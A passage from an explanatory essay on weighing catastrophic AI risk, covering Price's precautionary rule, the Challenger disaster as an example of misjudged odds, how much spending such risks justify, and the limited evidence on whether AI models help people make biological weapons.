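Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, accepts that the numbers are rough but thinks people have to use them anyway, because a government that ignores the risk is behaving as if it were close to zero. His rule is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

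Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather damaged the seals in its booster rockets. Managers had overruled engineers who warned against launching. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Neither group had many flights to go on. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, so the engineers' rough judgment was far more accurate than the managers' precise figure.

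Price suggests the risk that people accept in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit for AI. Even the superforecasters' figure is 38,000 times as high. He therefore criticizes a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk as "fearmongering" and urged people to concentrate on the harm AI does now. He thinks people should work on both, and that anyone who wants to set the larger danger aside needs a very strong case.

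One objection is that the rule would let anybody block anything by inventing a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. That answers the objection for AI, but the rule still doesn't determine how much to spend. A risk of 0.38% is easily large enough to justify investigation and cheap precautions, such as testing models before release. Giving up 8% of GDP would be justified only if the risk were much higher or there were good evidence that the money would reduce it.

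### When AI helps to cause a pandemic

Someone could use AI to help make a biological weapon, so adding separate estimates for AI and engineered pandemics could count the same disaster twice. Jones's two worst cases are such a weapon and a superintelligence that wipes people out itself. He told Gilson that the world avoided nuclear war when few people could start one, and asked whether anyone could prevent a disaster if eight billion people had "the red button".

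There is little evidence on how much AI helps. In a randomized trial published in 2026, people with little laboratory experience attempted a set of biology tasks, some using language models from mid-2025 and others using only the internet. Fewer than one in ten people in each group finished all the tasks, and the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but that could also have been due to chance. The trial suggests that those models didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers.

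The trial of beginners is weaker evidence about newer models, or about people who already have training. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and a trial of beginners can't confirm or refute a judgment about experts.

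AI could also help stop a pandemic, including one it had helped to cause. News-scanning software may give earlier warnings, and researchers already use AI to predict the shapes of proteins and look for new drugs. In 2020, though, Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days of seeing the virus's genome, then needed most of the year to test the vaccine and start making it in quantity. Faster trials and spare factories would have saved more time than a better design program, and they would help against any new virus.
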